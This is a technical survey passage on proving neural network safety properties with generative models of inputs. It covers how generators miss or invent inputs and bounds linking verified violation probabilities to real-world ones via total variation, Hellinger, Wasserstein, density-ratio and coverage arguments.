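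Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states for each of three systems: a taxiing aircraft, a simulated car following a lane, and a physical one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. Each generator was a small network distilled from a convolutional GAN, as in the taxiing study. It took ten latents, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and produced greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They adapted the lane-following generator to the physical car with only 400 hand-labelled photographs.

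They also trained the controllers to be easier to verify. They included the verifier's own bounds on how far the vehicle could drift in the training loss, trained more often on the starting states where those bounds were worst, and gradually increased the number of steps to be verified. The resulting controllers had clearly higher guaranteed probabilities than controllers from three existing methods for safe control, and followed the lane or runway about as well.

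The formula gives a looser bound than necessary. With 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.03, so the guaranteed probability can't exceed 97% even if the verifier succeeds every time. The 3/n rule for samples without a failure would give 99.85% from the same result. Each start is also a single state rather than a cell, which avoids the widening that comes from a range of starting positions. However, the result doesn't certify any particular region of starting states, unlike the result for the aircraft on the runway.

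## Where generators miss real inputs or invent false ones

The guarantee for the one-tenth-scale car assumes that every real image lies within a fixed distance of a generated one. Nobody can check this for every image the camera might take. Trained generators often depart from the real distribution P by missing some inputs that occur in use and producing others that never occur.

### How each error misleads

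Suppose a classifier f receives handwritten digits, half of them 3s and half 7s, but the generator produces only 3s. If f reads every 3 correctly and misreads every 7, the real violation probability P(U) is 0.5, while the probability under the generator, Q(U), is 0. A verifier can then prove that no violation exists among the generated inputs.

Suppose another generator draws 3s, 7s and unrecognisable blends of the two, each a third of the time. If f classifies every real digit correctly but fails on the blends, P(U) is 0 and Q(U) is 1/3. The verifier returns a false alarm and can't prove a property that holds on every input f will receive.

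Invented inputs do not invalidate a completed yes-or-no proof, but they can make a computed probability too high or too low. If f misreads every 7 but gives an acceptable answer on the blends, Q(U) is 1/3 for the generator with blends, while the true probability is 1/2. The estimate is too low because the generator gives the blends probability that should go to the digits.

The training method influences which error a generator tends to make, as Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain. Maximum likelihood, the basis for training VAEs and normalizing flows, minimises KL(P‖Q). This divergence becomes infinite if the generator gives no probability to some real inputs, but it penalises fake-looking images very little. KL(Q‖P) does the reverse. The original GAN loss corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages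 the KL divergences of P and Q from an equal mixture of the two. For the two digit generators, the values are:

| Generator | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s only | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 3s, 7s and blends | 0.41 | infinite | 0.13 |

Someone who wants a proof should prefer a generator that invents false inputs to one that misses real ones. This is an argument for likelihood-based training, which tends to produce the first kind but doesn't guarantee it. A VAE's likelihood treats each image as the decoder's output plus random pixel noise, so a real image that the decoder can't reproduce adds only a finite penalty. Verifiers then analyse the decoder without the noise, so their proofs don't cover that image.

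### Dropped groups and rare cases

A mode is a group of similar inputs, such as all the 7s, and a generator drops a mode when it leaves that group out. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) trained generators on 50,000 numbers from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred at −10 and 10. The VAE produced numbers around both peaks but also many between them. The GAN produced few in between but missed parts of the peaks.

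A diffusion model avoided both faults in that test. On real 3s and 7s it again kept the two digits apart, but it generated them in the wrong proportions. That is enough to make Q(U) wrong even when no input is missing. A diffusion model also runs its network many times to make one image, so placing it in front of f would give the verifier a far deeper network to analyse.

A generator can also miss inputs that are missing from its training set. If a situation arises in one image out of 10,000, a random training set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Kang, Feldt and Yoo warn in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) that a VAE trained on few faces from an ethnic group will rarely generate such faces, so it is a poor tool for finding failures on them.

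The latent space may also be too small to represent unusual inputs. Kang and colleagues encoded an oddly written 7 with VAEs that had only one or two latent dimensions, and the decoders turned it into a 3, a 4 or a 9. The same VAEs usually reconstructed ordinary digits as the right digit, so a user who looked only at typical reconstructions would not have noticed the problem.

### A thin sheet in pixel space

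Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if a generator built from weighted sums and the usual activation functions has fewer latent variables than output pixels, its images have zero volume in pixel space. The images form something like a thin sheet. If the real images also lie on a thin sheet, the two sheets will almost never coincide over any stretch, because a slight random shift of either one is enough to end such an overlap.

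A second theorem follows from this. Under mild conditions, a perfect discriminator between real and generated images exists, both KL divergences are infinite, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum, log 2. This holds even if the sheets are extremely close together.

Suppose the generator is the V-shaped G(z) = (z, |z|) and the real inputs are (z, |z| + 0.01), the same V raised by 0.01. The generator then misses every real input, and every input it produces is false. For the network f that adds its two inputs, with a limit of 3, the probability of a violation is still almost the same on real inputs, where P(U) is 0.0675, as on generated ones, where Q(U) is 0.0668. The two are close because f changes little over a distance of 0.01, which the verifier has not checked. Another network could be right everywhere on the generated V and wrong everywhere on the real one.

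An image classifier can learn to react to differences between real and generated images that people would overlook. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 rounds, froze the generator each time and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminators told real images from generated ones with perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even after 25 rounds, when the generated images looked remarkably good.

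### Bridges between classes

A neural network generator is continuous, so a gradual change in z produces a gradual change in the image. A Gaussian latent space is connected, so the set of generated images must be connected too. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) point out in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* that when data fall into separate groups, a generator that covers all the groups must also produce images between them.

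Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how many. Let D be the distance between two equally common groups, and let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches distances. If the generator produces both groups equally often, its precision α, the share of generated inputs that fall among the real ones, must satisfy

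α + (D / (√(2π)·L)) · e^(−t²/2) ≤ 1, where t = Φ⁻¹(α/2).

The reason is easiest to see with one latent number. The output has to cross a distance D and moves at most L for each unit of z, so the crossing uses up a latent interval of length at least D/L. For both groups to be equally likely, this interval has to sit around zero, where the Gaussian is densest. The bridge then has a probability of at least

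2Φ(D/(2L)) − 1.

This is 38% if L equals D, 4% if L is ten times D and 0.4% if L is a hundred times D. The published inequality is slightly looser and gives 36% in the first case. Adding latent dimensions doesn't lower these percentages. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that a flat strip through the centre has the lowest probability of any gap that keeps the two regions the same distance apart.

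A generator needs more bridges to cover more groups. Tanielian and colleagues proved that its precision falls towards zero as the number of groups grows, if D and L stay fixed and the generator still covers every group. The proof assumes that the groups divide the latent space equally. When L equals D, their formula gives an upper limit on precision of 33% for 100 groups and 21% for 1,000, and they expect the true limits to be lower.

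Salmona and colleagues proved a related result about the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set. For two equally common groups, this distance is at least Φ(D/(2L)) − 1/2, or 0.19 when L equals D. P and Q must therefore give some set of inputs probabilities that differ by at least that much, but it need not be the violation set. They also showed that, to match two Gaussian peaks of width 1 centred at −m and m perfectly, a generator must be steep enough that L is at least e^(m²/2), which is 90 for m = 3 and about 5 × 10^21 for m = 10.

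A large L also causes problems. When Salmona and colleagues capped L at 1 with a common method for stabilising GANs, the GAN concentrated on one peak. As they raised the cap, it began to produce both peaks but became more prone to collapse. A generator with a large L is probably also harder to verify, because it maps a small latent box to very different images.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in robotics in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. They studied generators that turn random noise into movements, where several separate paths may reach the same goal. They proved an upper limit on the number of modes that can each have a probability above τ. For τ = 0.01 the limit is 1 + 545·L/Δ, where Δ is the smallest distance between modes. This limit is very loose, because it allows sixteen modes once L is about 3% of Δ, and L/Δ was at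 least sixty times that in every trained network.

Their measurements are more informative than the theorem. In two navigation tasks, L was about 8 and 18 times Δ, almost no invalid paths appeared between the modes, and the simulated agent succeeded at least 99% of the time. In two harder tasks with 16 modes, L was 2.6 and 1.7 times Δ. The measured share of invalid paths between modes was 0.46 and 0.55, and the agent succeeded 47% and 41% of the time, although the generator covered all 16 modes in one task and 15 in the other.

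This matters more for verification when there are gaps between groups of real inputs. The pictures from a car's camera change gradually as the car moves, and Salmona and colleagues suggest that GANs and VAEs do well on celebrity faces because faces don't form well-separated groups. Digits and product categories are more likely to be separate. An engineer can then train one generator for each class, verify each with f and weight the results by how common the classes are. Tanielian and colleagues instead discard the latent vectors where the generator changes fastest. This works well for sampling, but a verifier would have to exclude the same vectors, which don't form a simple box.

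### How far the choice of generator changes the answer

Fijalkow and Gupta used one GAN per digit, so their images contain no bridges between digits. Their two definitions also treat each digit separately. A classifier f is δ-correct if, for every class c with generator G_c,

Pr[f(G_c(z)) = c] ≥ 1 − δ.

It is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c,

Pr[f(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z] ≥ 1 − δ.

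The stricter definition requires the classifier to be correct everywhere in a neighbourhood of most latent vectors z. Checking this takes both sampling and verification, because the probability is estimated from random draws of z and each draw needs a proof about its neighbourhood.

In practice they measured only correctness, because a decent estimate of robustness would have needed tens of thousands of proofs, each taking from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. Instead, they searched for pairs of nearby latent vectors with different labels, and found some within a minute for the classifiers they attacked. These pairs show that the classifiers aren't robust everywhere, but not how often robustness fails.

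The figures below come from sampling, so they are not sound bounds. The "simple" GANs were trained on the standard digits and the "augmented" GANs on the distorted ones.

| Classifier | Simple GANs | Augmented GANs | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 98.89% | 92.82% | 99.79% |
| Medium, standard training | 99.15% | 93.16% | 99.76% |
| Large, standard training | 99.38% | 93.80% | 99.80% |
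| Small, augmented training | 97.84% | 95.20% | 99.90% |
| Medium, augmented training | 99.11% | 96.53% | 99.86% |
| Large, augmented training | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |
| Adversarial training | 98.87% | 93.17% | 99.60% |
| Defensive distillation | 99.64% | 94.78% | 99.17% |

The ranking of the classifiers depends on the generator. Defensive distillation ranks last on the test set but first on the simple GANs, and the reverse is true of the small classifier with augmented training. Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that robust training helps with rotated and shifted digits absent from the training data. The table supports this only weakly, since the adversarially trained network scores lower on the augmented GANs than the large ordinary network.

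Five human judges rated 100 generated digits. All five rated 63 "near-perfect", at least one found another 26 distorted but clear, and at least one found eight more hard to identify. The paper reports 96 correctly identified digits, but these groups add up to 97, so one of the counts must be wrong.

Even a few unrecognisable images matter because the error rates are so low. If about 4% of the generated digits are unrecognisable, they could account for all of the small classifier's 1.1% error on the simple GANs, but not all of its 7.2% error on the augmented GANs unless those produced more unrecognisable images. That can't be checked from the published results, which don't include a separate human test for each GAN.

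A finding by Fijalkow and Gupta seems to contradict the table. They split a larger collection, with about 34,000 images of each digit, into two halves and trained a GAN on each half in the same way. Every classifier did about equally well with both GANs. They infer that the choice of generator matters little, provided it is reasonably good and well trained.

Two random halves of one collection contain the same kinds of handwriting, so the GANs' agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend much on which examples were in the training set. The GANs would still agree if they shared the same errors. If the collection contains no digits from children, neither GAN will generate any, and two identical training procedures may well drop the same unusual styles. The augmented GANs differ in the kind of data they were trained on, and this changed the answer for the small classifier by six percentage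 points. A more demanding test would compare different families of generator trained on digits from different groups of writers.

### Measuring what is missing

Katz and colleagues devised a recall measure for the taxiing aircraft that looks for missing images directly. For each real image x with recorded state s, a verifier searches the permitted latent vectors for the closest image the generator can make:

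d(x) = the smallest value of ‖x − G(s, z)‖.

Recall at radius r is the share of real images with d(x) ≤ r. Checking random samples would give only an upper bound on d(x), since the samples might miss a closer image. The verifier's branch-and-bound search finds d(x) to within a chosen tolerance.

The measure clearly showed the flaw in the small generator that drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. That generator's distances were larger and more spread out than the distilled generator's, and its worst match lacked large parts of a dash. The distilled generator's worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

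Katz and colleagues computed recall on the same 10,000 images they had used for training. A generator may reproduce those images better than new ones from the same runway, and the test doesn't measure recall in light or weather missing from the training set. Images from a separate drive would have made a much better test and required no new method.

Pixel distance is also a crude measure of how much a difference between images matters. In an image of 8 by 16 pixels, a distance of 1 could be a change of 0.09 in every pixel, which slightly alters the brightness, or a change of 0.5 in four pixels, which might erase part of a dash. Salmona and colleagues considered pixel distance unsuitable for comparing digits and used a learned measure instead.

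Recall also doesn't measure how likely the generator is to produce an image. A generator that drew the dash only once in a million images would still get full credit for it. This doesn't matter for the taxiing proof, which covers every permitted latent vector, but it would matter for a bound on Q(U).

A check that takes less computation is to encode and decode held-out images and see whether a classifier still recognises them. Kang and colleagues did this with photographs of ten kinds of object at 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier's accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% on reconstructions from a large, deep VAE and 32.6% on reconstructions from a simple one. The simple VAE evidently loses much of what makes the objects recognisable. The check can make a generator look worse than it is, because the encoder may not choose the best latent vector.

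### Standard scores for generators

Researchers who build generators usually report other scores, such as precision and recall. In the original definition, as Tanielian and colleagues set it out, maximum precision is the probability under Q of the region where real inputs occur, and maximum recall is the probability under P of the region that the generator can reach. These scores correspond to the two errors, but recall can be zero even when the images are good. This happens if the real inputs have a density over pixel space and the generator has fewer latent numbers than pixels, because its images then lie on a thin sheet that has zero probability under P. Tanielian and colleagues point out that recall is also zero if a generator never produces a false input but gives some positive probability to one particular image.

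A later version works with samples by drawing a ball around each generated image that reaches its k-th nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as covered if it falls inside any ball. Precision is calculated the same way, with real and generated images swapped. Tanielian and colleagues proved that the two versions agree in the limit of large samples if both distributions have densities within fixed positive bounds. The later version therefore also compares the regions that P and Q cover, not how much probability they put in each part.

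A single outlier can inflate this recall. Suppose the generated values are 1, 2, 3 and 100, and k is 1. The ball around 100 extends to its nearest neighbor, 3, so a real value of 50 counts as covered even though the closest generated value is 47 away. Katz and colleagues' score doesn't have this problem because the user fixes the radius in advance.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of the features that an image-recognition network computes from real and generated images. A poor score doesn't show whether the generator misses real images or invents false ones. Leaving out a situation that occurs once in 10,000 images would hardly change the mean or covariance.

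According to research that Salmona and colleagues cite, common GAN benchmarks also give higher scores to a generator that memorises its training images than to one that is less exact but covers more of the real distribution. A generator that only stored its training images could therefore have excellent scores, but verifying f with it would be no better than running f on the training set.

### Asking people

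Human judgement is the most direct test for invented images. Kang and colleagues searched a VAE's latent space for characters that a classifier could barely assign to one class or another. They recruited about 300 people to rate the digits and 300 to rate the letters. Each person rated how closely an image resembled two named characters, from 1 to 5.

The sum of the two ratings was meant to show whether an image was acceptable at all. For digits, it averaged 6.12 for the VAE's images and 6.24 for genuine ones. For letters, the averages were 6.55 and 6.44, and neither difference was statistically significant. Static would have scored close to 2, so the VAE's images were clearly better than noise. But the sum can't separate natural digits from bridge images, because a perfect 7 that looks nothing like a 9 scores 5 + 1 = 6, and a bridge image that half resembles both scores 3 + 3 = 6.

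Measured by the difference between the two ratings, the VAE's images were the most confusing of the four kinds tested in 55% of the comparisons for digits and 58% for letters. Kang and colleagues wanted confusing images because they were looking for boundary cases. In verification, however, an image that people can read as either a 7 or a 9 has no correct label, and a verifier checking a property that requires one will count the image as a violation half the time without justification.

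These images came from a search near the decision boundary, not random sampling from Q, so the ratings don't show what share of the VAE's ordinary output is confusing. Such a study also can't reveal real images that the generator misses, because participants see only what the generator produces. The similarity score from the DFV experiments, which replaces the human judge with a second VAE, has the same limitation.

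### Sorting counterexamples

Wu and colleagues acknowledge in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that their guarantee is only as good as the generator. They argue that counterexamples reduce this problem because, if verification fails, an engineer can inspect the counterexample to see whether the network under test or the generator is at fault. A badly generated image may show where the generator needs more training data. Robey repeats the argument in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

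Inspecting the image often shows whether f or G is at fault. If people who haven't been told f's answer all read the image as an 8 and f reads it as a 3, f is wrong. If they can't read it, G is at fault. If they read it as a 3 although it came from the generator for 8s, G has supplied the wrong label and f is right. Katz and colleagues relied on inspection when they narrowed the taxiing generator's latent range. Repeatedly removing latent vectors until the proof succeeds could remove real failures along with the defects, so they sensibly checked recall again afterwards.

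Inspection is less reliable when the image looks normal. The discriminators that Arjovsky and Bottou trained could tell good-looking generated images from real ones almost at once, so f might also be reacting to a trace of the generator that people can't see. An engineer would need a real photograph of a similar scene to find out.

One counterexample also doesn't show how much of Q(U) comes from false images. Verifiers tend to return extreme cases, so the engineer should draw latent vectors at random, keep those that cause violations and have people sort the resulting images into plausible and false. For a violation probability of 1.1%, about 9,000 draws would yield 100 violations. If people judged 80 of those images false, roughly 0.2 percentage points of the 1.1% would come from plausible images.

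The argument fails completely for missing inputs. In the example where the generator draws only 3s and f misreads every 7, verification succeeds, so there is no counterexample to inspect. Wu and colleagues say that a successful proof covers a large class of inputs. That may be true, but the proof doesn't show which inputs are outside that class.

Finding the inputs that G misses requires real data. One useful check is to take real inputs on which f has failed and search for the closest image to each that G can generate. If G can't produce a close match, Q(U) leaves out failures that have already happened. This check can't reveal situations that nobody has recorded.

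## What a verified bound says about real inputs

A photograph that the generator can't reproduce proves that P and Q differ, but it doesn't show how far P(U) may lie from a verified bound on Q(U). That requires an inequality that accounts for the generator's error. Four useful inequalities measure this error by total variation distance, Wasserstein distance, a ratio of densities, and the share of real inputs close to generated ones. Published papers supply the main steps for the first two. We derive the density-ratio and coverage inequalities here, along with the calculations for the small example.

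In that example, the generated inputs are (z, |z|), their sum must not exceed 3, and Q(U) is 0.0668.

### Adding the total variation distance

By definition, P(U) and Q(U) can't differ by more than the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), so

P(U) ≤ Q(U) + TV(P, Q).

The distance is usually much larger than the verified bound, so a stronger proof about Q(U) barely lowers the bound on P(U). If the distance is 0.01 and a verifier proves that Q(U) is at most one in a million, P(U) is at most 0.010001. If the verifier proves only that Q(U) is at most one in ten thousand, P(U) is at most 0.0101.

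Suppose that in the small example 1% of real inputs form a tight cluster at (4, 0), which the generator never produces, and the other 99% follow Q. Every input in the cluster violates the property, so P(U) is 0.99 × 0.0668 + 0.01, or 0.0761. The total variation distance is 0.01, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0768. Someone who knows only Q(U) and the distance can't improve on this inequality, because P could be Q with 1% of the probability moved from safe inputs to violating ones.

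The inequality is useless when the generated images lie on a thin sheet that real images almost never fall exactly on. For example, when the real inputs lie on the V raised by 0.01, the distance is 1 and the bound exceeds 1, although P(U) is only 0.0675. Arjovsky and Bottou's theorems suggest that this is normal for image generators with few latent numbers.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H instead, which compares the square roots of the two densities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the notation used here, with h = H²(2 − H²), their bound on the error rate becomes

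P(U) ≤ Q(U) + 2(1 − H²)·√(h·Q(U)·(1 − Q(U))) + h·(1 − 2Q(U)),

provided that H² is at most 1 − √Q(U). For Q(U) = 0.000001 and H = 0.1, this gives about 0.020. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 is compatible with a total variation distance as high as 0.14, so the formula is a real improvement when Q(U) is tiny. It still can't go below h, which is 0.0199 here. That is exactly the weight of a missed cluster that would produce a Hellinger distance of 0.1.

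The formula gives a worse bound when violations are common. In the small example with the missed cluster, H is 0.071 and the formula gives a bound of 0.125, while the total variation distance gives 0.0768.

The method is attractive because it treats f as a black box. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, using only samples from the known distribution. In their tests on specific shifts, they didn't have to estimate the distance because they created the shifts, either by changing the class proportions or by mixing two sets of coloured digits in known amounts. They describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. Even if it could be estimated, the distance would be 1, its maximum, for a generator that produces a thin sheet.

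### Why a flow's likelihood does not give the distance

A normalizing flow assigns a density to every real image, so it might seem possible to compute its distance from P. The usual link is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to map photographs to latent vectors that roughly follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and then fit such a mixture. A classifier based on the fitted Gaussians has a formula that certifies how much an input can change without changing the answer. If the KL divergence from the true latent distribution to the fitted mixture is at most ε, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower on the true distribution than on the mixture. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality and then the total variation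 inequality to the set of certified inputs. A divergence of 0.02 could lower certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues assume a value for ε rather than measuring it. As evidence, they report that every class passed a statistical test of the skewness and tails of its latent vectors. The test found no departure from a Gaussian in those two respects, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the divergence.

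A flow doesn't solve this problem, because

KL(P‖Q) = −E_P[log q(x)] − H(P),

where H(P) now stands for the entropy of the real data. The first term is the average negative log-likelihood, which an engineer can estimate on held-out images. Nobody knows the entropy. Likelihood can therefore show which of two flows has the lower divergence, since the entropy cancels in the comparison, but not how far either is from P.

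Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, estimated the entropy by training models of increasing size to predict images one colour value at a time, then fitting a curve to the loss. The curve flattens towards a limit, which they interpret as the entropy. This assumes that an infinitely large model would match the data exactly. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) interprets the limit of its own fitted curves in the same way.

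For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, Henighan and colleagues obtained 2.20 nats per colour value from a fit to model size and 2.21 from a fit to computing power. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the estimates are about 6,760 and 6,790 nats per image. They differ by less than half a percent, but that is still 31 nats, some of which may be due to rounding. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01 only if the divergence is at most 0.0002 nats, and it guarantees nothing once the divergence reaches 2 nats. Even for images of 8 by 8 pixels, where Henighan and colleagues consider their largest models nearly perfect, the estimated divergence is still a few nats.

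A sharper inequality takes advantage of a small Q(U). The KL divergence can't increase when we record only whether each input violates the property, and it follows that

P(U) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln 2)/ln(1/Q(U)).

With a divergence of 31 nats, though, this is empty unless Q(U) is below about 2 × 10^−14.

According to *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018), more data wouldn't remove the uncertainty. To prove that a flow's divergence is small, an engineer needs a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy. McAllester and Stratos consider bounds that use only how often items repeat in a sample and that hold for every possible distribution. With N samples, such a bound will almost never exceed ln(2kN²), where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. For 50,000 images and k = 100, the limit is about 27 nats, far below the 6,760 nats estimated from the fitted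 curves. The limit is this low because a sample without repeats gives the same bound whether the distribution covers 10^12 images or 10^2,000. A stronger guarantee would have to assume something about the distribution of images.

A good likelihood also doesn't imply that most generated images are realistic. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. Its density is at least a hundredth of the good model's everywhere, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Hardly anyone would notice this difference, because models of small colour photographs can differ by thousands of nats. If the good model were perfect and the noise never resembled a photograph, the total variation distance between the mixture and the real distribution would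 be 0.99. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports a milder conflict in practice, where models with better likelihood often have slightly worse FID scores.

### Widening the violation set

The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) can be small even when P and Q never overlap. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let U_r contain every input within a distance r of the violation set. Then

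P(U) ≤ Q(U_r) + W(P, Q)/r.

For the proof, define a ramp that equals 1 on U and falls in a straight line to 0 at distance r:

ramp(x) = max(0, 1 − distance(x, U)/r).

P(U) is at most the average of the ramp under P, because the ramp equals 1 on U. The average under Q is at most Q(U_r), because the ramp is 0 outside U_r. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing one distribution with another raises the average of a function by at most its steepest slope times the Wasserstein distance between them. The ramp's steepest slope is 1/r, so its average under P exceeds its average under Q by at most the Wasserstein distance divided by r, which is the second term.

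When the real inputs lie on the V raised by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance W is 0.01. With r = 0.3, the widened set contains every input whose sum exceeds 2.58. Its probability under Q is 0.099, and W/r adds 0.033, for a bound of 0.132. This is about twice the true value of 0.0675, but the total variation distance gave no bound. A smaller r reduces the first term and increases the second, and 0.132 is about the lowest bound that any choice of r gives.

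This approach also can't practically verify that violations are very rare, because a bound of one in a million would require an average displacement of less than a millionth of r. A missed cluster also raises the bound substantially, because the Wasserstein distance increases by the cluster's weight multiplied by its distance from the generated inputs. For the cluster at (4, 0), the Wasserstein distance is 0.041 and the best bound is 0.21, almost three times the true value.

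The engineer also needs a value for W. Gokavarapu and colleagues take it as given, either as a design choice or as a confidence bound from data. A confidence bound is generally hard to obtain when the data vary in many ways, because the error in estimating W from n samples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for data with d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error with ten dimensions would take about a thousand times as many samples.

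The verifier's task also becomes harder, because it must bound the probability that some input within r of G(z) violates the property. This requires adding a disturbance to every pixel between G and f. Gokavarapu and colleagues avoid this step for losses that change gradually with the input by multiplying W by a proven limit on the loss's slope, but that limit tends to be loose for large networks. In a synthetic test by Weber and colleagues, two Wasserstein certificates became looser as the network grew wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate barely changed.

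### Multiplying by a ratio of densities

All the bounds so far add something to Q(U), so they can't preserve a very small probability. A multiplicative bound can. If the density of real inputs is nowhere more than M times the density of generated ones, then

P(U) ≤ M·Q(U).

Integrating both densities over U proves it. With M = 100, a verified bound of one in a million on Q(U) gives a bound of one in ten thousand on P(U).

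This inequality remains useful even when the generator invents many inputs. For the model that produces 99% noise, M is at most 100 if the remaining 1% follows P exactly, so the bound is still informative even though the total variation distance is 0.99. The bound becomes useless when the generator misses real inputs, because M is infinite if the generator has zero density where real inputs occur. This happens with both the missed cluster and the raised V.

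M can be infinite even when the generator can produce every real input. Suppose the real inputs lie on the V, but their z has a standard deviation of 1.5, while the generator uses 1. The ratio of the real density to the generator's then grows without limit as z moves away from zero. If the real z has a standard deviation of 0.8 instead, the ratio peaks at 1.25 and the bound is 0.084, compared with a true value of 0.030.

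This suggests verifying with a latent distribution that is deliberately too wide. If the real inputs correspond to standard Gaussian latent vectors and the verifier uses a standard deviation of 1.5, M is 1.5^d, where d is the number of latent dimensions. M is then 2.25 for two dimensions but about 4 × 10^17 for a hundred, so the precaution is practical only in small latent spaces.

An engineer can also set a finite M and account separately for the inputs where the ratio exceeds it:

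P(U) ≤ M·Q(U) + P(inputs where the ratio exceeds M).

For the missed cluster, M = 0.99 covers everything on the V, and the second term is 0.01. The result, 0.0761, is exact, but the weight of the missed inputs is again an additive term. A finite sample also cannot establish M with certainty, because the ratio might be very large in a region the sample missed.

### Measuring coverage with real inputs

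The coverage inequality replaces the distance between distributions with something an engineer can count. Suppose a verifier has proved that the property holds for every input within a distance r of G(z), for every z in the latent region. Any real input that violates the property must then lie farther than r from all those images, so

P(U) ≤ P(inputs farther than r from every image in the region).

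The right-hand side is the miss rate, which is 1 minus the coverage at distance r. Neither Q(U) nor the latent distribution appears in the inequality. The generator only describes a set of inputs, and the probability comes entirely from real data.

In the small example, if the latent region runs from −4 to 1.4 and r is 0.141, the largest sum within distance r of any generated input is 3, so the proof succeeds. The table compares all four inequalities for the two imperfect generators, using the best r for the Wasserstein bound.

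| | Missed cluster of weight 0.01 | V raised by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True P(U) | 0.0761 | 0.0675 |
| Total variation | 0.0768 | no bound |
| Wasserstein | 0.21 | 0.132 |
| Density ratio, single M | no bound | no bound |
| Coverage | 0.0762 | 0.0675 |

The coverage bound is almost exact here because the proof covers inputs right up to the boundary of the violation set. These calculations also require knowing P completely, which nobody does in practice.

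The engineer takes n held-out real inputs and counts the misses, which are inputs farther than r from the generated images. If there are no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 50 misses among 10,000 inputs, it is below about 0.63% at the same confidence. The inputs must be independent draws from P that played no part in training the generator, and the engineer must choose the region and r before looking at them. Katz and colleagues used the right measure for the taxiing aircraft but computed it on training images.

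The measurement doesn't require a verifier. To show that an input is covered, the engineer only needs to find one latent vector in the region whose image is close enough to it, for example with an encoder followed by a short gradient search. If the search misses a suitable vector, the engineer counts the input as uncovered, which makes the bound looser but still valid. The engineer can also leave out latent boxes for which the proof failed, as long as inputs then count as covered only if they are close to an image from one of the remaining boxes.

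Ma and colleagues use a stricter version of this argument, which assumes no misses. They say that this assumption depends on having enough training data and a sufficiently expressive generator, but neither ensures that it holds for every image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* likewise relies on Wong and Kolter's theorem about learned perturbation sets. One could count the misses instead of making these assumptions.

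In a control loop, the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of images. If each image has at most a 0.1% chance of being a miss, a journey with 16 images has at most a 1.6% chance of containing one, whether or not misses tend to cluster. The engineer must measure the miss rate on images from actual journeys, comparing each image with generated images for the same physical state.

The size of r is the main practical obstacle. The colour braking model of Akinwande and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of 0.118 per colour value on images with 3,072 values, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.118 × √3,072, or about 6.5. Emmanouilidis and colleagues certified 84.5% of photographs of the same size at a radius of 0.25, but only 40.5% at a radius of 1. The tasks differ, but a proof that extends 6.5 from every generated image seems far from feasible. The taxiing aircraft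 case is more promising because its images have only 128 pixels, and the best generator's error of 0.032 corresponds to a distance of about 0.36.

### Testing the network directly

The engineer can bound P(U) more simply by running f on n real held-out inputs. If none violates the property, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. This method requires no generator or proof and works for networks of any size.

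The coverage inequality can't give a tighter bound than direct testing on the same inputs. The verifier has proved that every covered input satisfies the property, so violations can occur only among the misses, and there are usually far fewer violations than misses. If 50 of 10,000 inputs are misses but f handles all of them correctly, direct testing bounds the violation rate at 0.03% and coverage bounds it at 0.63%.

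A cleverer use of the generator wouldn't help. McAllester and Stratos prove that if an event has a probability of at most 1/n, the chance of not seeing it in n samples is at least one in four. Suppose a method uses n real inputs, makes no assumption about P, and concludes that P(U) is below 1/n. We can form a new distribution that produces an input violating the property with probability 1/n and otherwise follows P. Its violation probability is at least 1/n, but in at least a quarter of cases the sample contains none of the added inputs and looks just like a sample from P. The method then wrongly concludes that the violation probability is below 1/n.

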